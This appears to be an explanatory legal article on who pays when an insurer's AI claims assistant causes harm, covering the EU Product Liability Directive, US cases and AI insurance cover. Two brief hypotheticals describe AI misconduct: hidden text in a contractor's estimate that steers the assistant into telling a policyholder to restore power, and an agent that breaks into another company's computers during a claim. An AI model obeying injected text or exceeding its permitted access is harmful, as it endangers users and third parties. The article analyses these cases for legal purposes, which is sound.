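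When several companies cause the same harm, the law may make them jointly and severally liable, meaning the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. If a court blames the insurer for 40 per cent of a $100,000 injury and the developer for 60 per cent, the injured person can still collect $100,000 from the insurer. The insurer can then claim $60,000 from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, the insurer bears the loss, not the injured person. Some US states limit each company's liability to its own share for some or all losses, so the injured person bears that risk.

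The companies' contract matters again when one later claims against the other. A liability cap that has no effect on the policyholder's claim may still prevent the insurer from recovering much of what it paid her.

### Software becomes a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The insurer is the provider of its assistant under the AI Act, so it would probably be the manufacturer under the directive, even though it sells insurance, not software.

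The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after" that date, which left out products launched on the day itself, so the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May to "after 8 December 2026".

An assistant that the insurer launched last summer will stay under the 1985 law. Lawyers used to dispute whether that law covered software (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). But if the insurer substantially modifies the assistant in January, the Directive treats it as a new product and the new rules apply. Companies that often update their AI products may therefore come under the new law sooner than they expect.

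### Which losses count

The Directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| What the assistant causes | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A policyholder gets an electric shock after following its advice | Yes, including medical costs and lost income |
| A policyholder suffers medically recognised psychological damage | Yes |
| Mould spreads through a private house | Yes |
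| Mould spreads through a shop used only for business | No |
| A policyholder permanently loses family photographs from a computer | Yes |
| A policyholder pays for repairs that her policy does not cover | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A stranger sees a policyholder's medical details | No, but data protection law may apply |
| A policyholder gets worse treatment because of her ethnic origin | No, but discrimination law may apply |

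The gap for financial losses matters because AI agents increasingly handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the new rules with JPMorgan's terms, which make customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures someone, even if the company was not at fault, but the Directive will not cover a customer's loss when the agent makes a bad payment.

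The Directive covers damage to private homes. In the earlier example of 600 policyholders with $3 million of mould damage, the insurer could recover at most $240,000 under its contract with Anthropic. But if the new rules applied and the policyholders could show that Claude was defective, they could claim the whole $3 million directly from Anthropic. The Directive does not allow any contract or national law to limit an injured person's claim.

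The Directive also lets someone who has taken over an injured person's rights bring the claim, as insurers often do after paying for a loss. The insurer in this example might try to use its policyholders' uncapped rights against Anthropic. Anthropic would reply that the insurer had agreed to the cap and was partly responsible itself. The Directive protects the injured person from the cap but does not clearly settle whether the insurer can avoid it.

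### Is bad advice a defective product?

The Directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. This could be a serious obstacle for the policyholder in the basement, because her injury resulted from advice.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *Krone*, a 2021 case under the old law. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the printed newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was not part of what made the newspaper a product.

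In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat. A US federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book, but suggested that product liability might apply to software that doesn't work as designed.

Anthropic or the insurer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the horseradish column. The policyholder could reply that nobody wrote the answer and that the software produced it while running. Under the Directive, software can cause damage "through its execution", and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable if that behaviour causes harm. The policyholder's argument seems stronger, because the fault is in a system that produces dangerous answers and not in one printed sentence. But until the Court of Justice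 rules on a chatbot, a developer will have a respectable defence.

If the assistant is a product, it is defective when it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court would consider how the insurer presented it, who was likely to use it and what misuse was foreseeable. A warning that answers may be wrong cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the warning that Anthropic's contract requires the insurer to give would not be a complete defence for either company.

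### Who made the defective part?

An injured person can sue the manufacturer of the whole product and the manufacturer of a defective component. The insurer built the assistant, and Claude is probably a component of it. A digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions can also be a component, so AWS might be liable if an error during inference made the advice dangerous.

A component maker can defend itself by proving that the fault came from the finished product's design or from the customer's instructions. Anthropic would have a good defence if the insurer's system prompt told Claude to reassure policyholders and discourage them from calling an electrician, but a poor one if Claude gave the same advice without any system prompt.

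The exemption for free software could leave the insurer as the only party the injured person can sue. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the injured person can sue that company but not the software's developer. Meta would find it hard to use this exemption for Llama, because Meta is a business and Llama's licence restricts some companies. A volunteer group that published a model would have a better case for the exemption.

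Sellers and hosts are normally less likely to be liable than manufacturers. If an injured person cannot identify a responsible company established in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable only if it fails to do so within a month. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

### What fine-tuning changes

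A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into use, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger.

Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should instead apply the AI Act's idea of a substantial modification, so that a company which becomes a provider under the Act also becomes a manufacturer here. Companies would then not have to apply two definitions. But this would work badly if courts also borrowed the European Commission's computing threshold for models. Their test also considers risk, so Hacker and Holweg would count fine-tuning on biased or risky data as substantial even if it used little computing.

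Whether the developer controlled a change could matter more than how large the change was. Under the Directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the developer seems to have authorised the modification. If so, the developer could not escape liability by proving that the defect appeared only after it had released the original model. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore has a legal reason to test the fine-tuned models, whatever its contract requires.

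Liability is less clear when the insurer fine-tunes Llama on Bedrock. Meta's licence permits modifications, and that may count as consent to this one. Without Meta's consent, the insurer becomes the manufacturer of the tuned model. It could still avoid liability as the modifier by proving that the harm came from a part of the product that its changes did not affect. This will be difficult to prove with a language model, because fine-tuning on claim files can change how the model answers questions on other subjects.

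Hacker and Holweg would also use their comparison with the original model to divide liability. The developer would pay if the original produces the harmful answer in a statistically significant number of cases. Otherwise, the customer that modified it would pay. If both contributed, each would be liable for the whole loss. The developer may have retired the original by the time of the trial, so they propose a voluntary archive of original models. Under a new law, courts would presume that a developer was at fault if it had not deposited its model there.

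### Getting the evidence

The Directive helps claimants most with proof. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can require a company to compile technical records into a form she can understand, though it must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets.

A court could order Anthropic to disclose its safety tests to a policyholder with a plausible claim, even though the insurer's audit rights as a paying customer do not cover them.

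Defendants have to disclose only the evidence they have. If the insurer uses zero data retention, Anthropic will not have the conversation about the basement. The insurer probably will have it, because it keeps transcripts to deal with complaints. If a company fails to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

A court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can then try to prove the opposite, but this may be hard for a developer that cannot fully explain its own model.

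The companies' liability is not reduced because an outsider helped cause the harm. For example, a contractor might hide text in a repair estimate that makes the assistant tell a policyholder to switch the electricity back on. If the assistant was defective because it was so easy to manipulate, the policyholder can still claim her full loss from the insurer. A court may reduce her compensation if she was careless herself, for instance by ignoring an electrician who told her to stay out.

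Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers may well use it for unexpected effects such as emergent misalignment. But researchers reported emergent misalignment in 2025, so the defence would be weak for a model that a company tuned this year.

### Which countries are ready?

EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer summary, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft laws, and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

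Germany's parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. In Austria, public consultation on a ministry draft ended on 12 November, but according to Januschewsky, the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

A person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so a policyholder in a country that has not yet passed a new law would have to rely on the old one. The country's courts must interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as they can. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

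The national laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions. It is unclear whether the Directive allows this, since it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

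### The law that the EU withdrew

Claims outside the Directive, including those for financial loss and discrimination, depend on each country's law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some of these claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Hacker and Holweg think this left a significant gap, because a claimant who relies on fault must still prove it, which can be impossible when several companies contributed to the system.

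The European Parliament debated AI liability again on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates what companies must do, and does not itself give a policyholder compensation for wrong advice. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of AI companies.

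An injured third party may still have a claim under national law. In a 2013 case described by Hacker and Holweg, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that once Google knew its search engine was automatically suggesting defamatory phrases after people's names, it had to take reasonable steps to prevent such suggestions. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same principle to language models, including those that a customer has modified. They also note that in some countries, a company that breaks a rule meant to protect individuals must compensate them, and they think parts of the AI Act are rules of this kind.

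An insurer should therefore treat a complaint about dangerous advice as the start of a legal duty. If it ignores three reports that the assistant sends people into flooded basements, a policyholder who is later injured that way will have a much stronger case against it. If it forwards the reports to the developer, the developer will find it harder to say that it didn't know.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

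In North America, the clearest decision against a company that used a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

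Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

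The small claims tribunal made a final decision on the facts, but its rulings do not bind other courts. The chatbot's supplier was not a party, so the tribunal did not consider whether the supplier should share the cost. Still, the reasoning would apply easily to an insurer whose assistant promises a payment, and the loss in the case was purely financial.

### When a vendor acts for its customers

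*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a vendor might be directly liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and every company rejected him. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it was only a software supplier. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the claims to continue. US employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. If employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be their agent. Lin thought it should not matter whether software or a person rejected them.

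In May 2025 Lin also gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim as a group. Neither preliminary ruling decided whether the software had discriminated, and the first assumed that Mobley's allegations were true.

The theory depends on the wording of employment law, so it would not automatically make Anthropic liable for an insurer's decisions. It probably matters most for vendors of finished products. A company that sells software to accept or reject insurance claims resembles Workday more than a company that sells a general model and lets the customer decide how to use it does.

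### Reaching the supplier behind the chatbot

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she sued the company that ran the app, its founders and Google, which she alleged had contributed to the underlying technology.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The EU makes a similar distinction between software and information. The judge also let Garcia pursue claims against Google for allegedly manufacturing a component and assisting the wrongdoing. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage.

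The ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective or whether Google was liable. The ruling also relied on Garcia's allegations that Google was closely involved with the company. A model developer that had never heard of a particular customer could argue that its position was different.

| Case | Who faced the claim | What the decision-maker held | Status |
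|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The company that used the chatbot | It had to compensate a customer for wrong information | Final, but not binding on other courts |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | The vendor of recruitment software | It could be liable as the employers' agent | Preliminary rulings |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The app's developer, its founders and Google | Most claims could proceed, including against Google as a component maker | Settled after a preliminary ruling |

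There is no clear public example of a 2026 judgment that divided fault between a model developer and its business customer. This is partly because an injured person often needs only one defendant who can pay, and the companies can settle their own dispute privately. Their contract may also require arbitration, which usually produces no public ruling. Until such a judgment appears, predicting each company's share of fault is largely guesswork.

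### California and the proposed federal rule

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, an insurer whose AI agent approved a dangerous repair could not escape liability just because no employee had made the decision.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The injured person must still prove the rest of her case, and a defendant can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it. A defendant can also argue that somebody else was at fault, so the insurer could still blame the company that trained the AI, though not the AI itself.

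The SAFE AI Act, a proposed federal bill, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under the bill, if the insurer's agent broke into another company's computers while investigating a claim, that company could sue the developer, even though the standard contracts make the customer responsible for its agents. It is less clear whether wrong advice to a policyholder would count as an action. The bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and Congress could change it considerably.

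### A policyholder who loses money

Suppose the insurer's assistant runs on an untuned Claude model bought directly from Anthropic, and it tells a policyholder that her policy covers a collapsed garden wall. She pays a builder $20,000, and the insurer then rejects her claim because the policy excludes garden walls.

In the EU, the Product Liability Directive would not cover her loss, because it is purely financial. She would claim against the insurer under her contract or under national law on misleading information. In the United States, she could bring similar claims, and in many states she could also sue if the insurer had handled her insurance claim in bad faith. An American court would not have to follow *Moffatt*, but it might find the reasoning persuasive.

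In both places, the insurer would pay the policyholder and probably bear the loss itself. It would have difficulty recovering the $20,000 from Anthropic, because Anthropic never promised that Claude's answers would be right. If the policyholder sued Anthropic directly, she would have difficulty showing that it owed her a duty to protect her from financial loss.

The opposite mistake might cost the insurer much less. If the assistant wrongly told her that a loss was not covered, and she noticed in time, the insurer would owe her only what it should have paid anyway, plus any costs of the delay. It would suffer a real loss if she sued for bad faith. The greater danger is that she would believe the assistant and never claim.

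### A policyholder who is hurt

In the earlier example, the policyholder in the basement has $300,000 in medical costs and lost earnings, and a court values her pain and suffering at $100,000. Tests show that the original Claude model often gives the same dangerous advice, but the insurer never ran tests with questions about floods and electricity. The court might assign 75 per cent of the fault to Anthropic and 25 per cent to the insurer.

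If the EU Directive's new rules apply and the court accepts that Claude and the assistant are defective products, she can collect the full $400,000 from either company. She would probably choose the insurer, whose name she knows. The insurer could then claim Anthropic's $300,000 share, but would receive no more than $240,000 if the contractual cap applies to that claim. In that case, the insurer would bear at least $160,000, although its own share was only $100,000.

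If she sued Anthropic instead, Anthropic would have to pay her $400,000, because the cap does not bind her. It could then claim $100,000 from the insurer. Anthropic would bear the remaining $300,000, or less if a court accepted that one of the insurer's promises in the contract covered the claim. Her choice of defendant could therefore shift $60,000 from one company to the other.

The result would differ in California, where defendants in a negligence case are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. The insurer might have to pay her all $300,000 of her economic loss and a quarter of the $100,000 for pain, or $325,000 in total. She would also need to sue Anthropic to collect the other $75,000. The insurer could seek $225,000 from Anthropic. That amount is below the cap, but Anthropic might argue that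 its contract excluded the claim entirely.

| Place and loss | Whom she can most easily sue | Who probably pays first | What the insurer might recover from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, $20,000 of lost money | Insurer | Insurer | Probably nothing |
| US, $20,000 of lost money | Insurer | Insurer | Probably nothing |
| EU, $400,000 injury | Insurer or Anthropic | Insurer | Up to $240,000 |
| California, $400,000 injury | Insurer, with Anthropic for part of the loss | Insurer | Up to $225,000 |

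Her friend in the basement could make the same injury claims, except those that depend on the insurance contract. A health insurer that had paid the hospital could take over that part of the claim. A health insurer with thousands of patients is also more likely than an injured individual to have the money and patience to sue a developer.

If the insurer had bought its assistant from a small software company, it might have waived its right to recover from that company what it paid the injured person. The European Union lets small software manufacturers agree to such waivers with companies that use their components. The injured person keeps her full claim. The waivers help new software firms, but an insurer that signs one should expect to pay for the software firm's mistakes.

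### Will insurance pay?

Companies normally buy liability insurance for claims like these. General liability policies usually cover injuries and property damage, while professional or technology policies may cover customers' financial losses. Most older policies don't mention AI, so coverage often depends on whether their ordinary wording fits the claim.

Some insurers now exclude AI from their cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for harms such as defamation. If the insurer in the example had a policy with the broad exclusion, it might have to pay the policyholder in the basement entirely from its own funds.

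W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a still broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, covering almost any claim connected with the use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them. These forms are optional, so a customer should check its own policy, particularly at renewal.

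Insurers worry most about one faulty model causing thousands of losses at once. The same risk is an argument for the vendors' liability caps. If vendors and insurers both refuse to cover it, the customer will bear it.

Other insurers sell specific AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay legal costs and damages when an AI tool performs worse than expected. According to the Financial Times, the policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent, but not for a single wrong answer. This would suit an insurer whose assistant got worse after a model update, but would be much less useful if the assistant had always been wrong about electricity and nobody had noticed.

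This kind of insurance can also improve safety, because the insurer has to test the model to set a price. A customer that cannot inspect a developer's tests might still learn that an outside company had examined the finished product and was willing to insure it.

The EU's new rules make these gaps more urgent. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers published on 1 December, warned that the new law could leave businesses with risks their existing policies do not cover, and urged brokers to review those policies. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their product, cyber and technology policies cover software defects, lost data and psychological injury. A company that has never thought of itself as a manufacturer, such as an insurer that built its own claims assistant, may have no product liability insurance.
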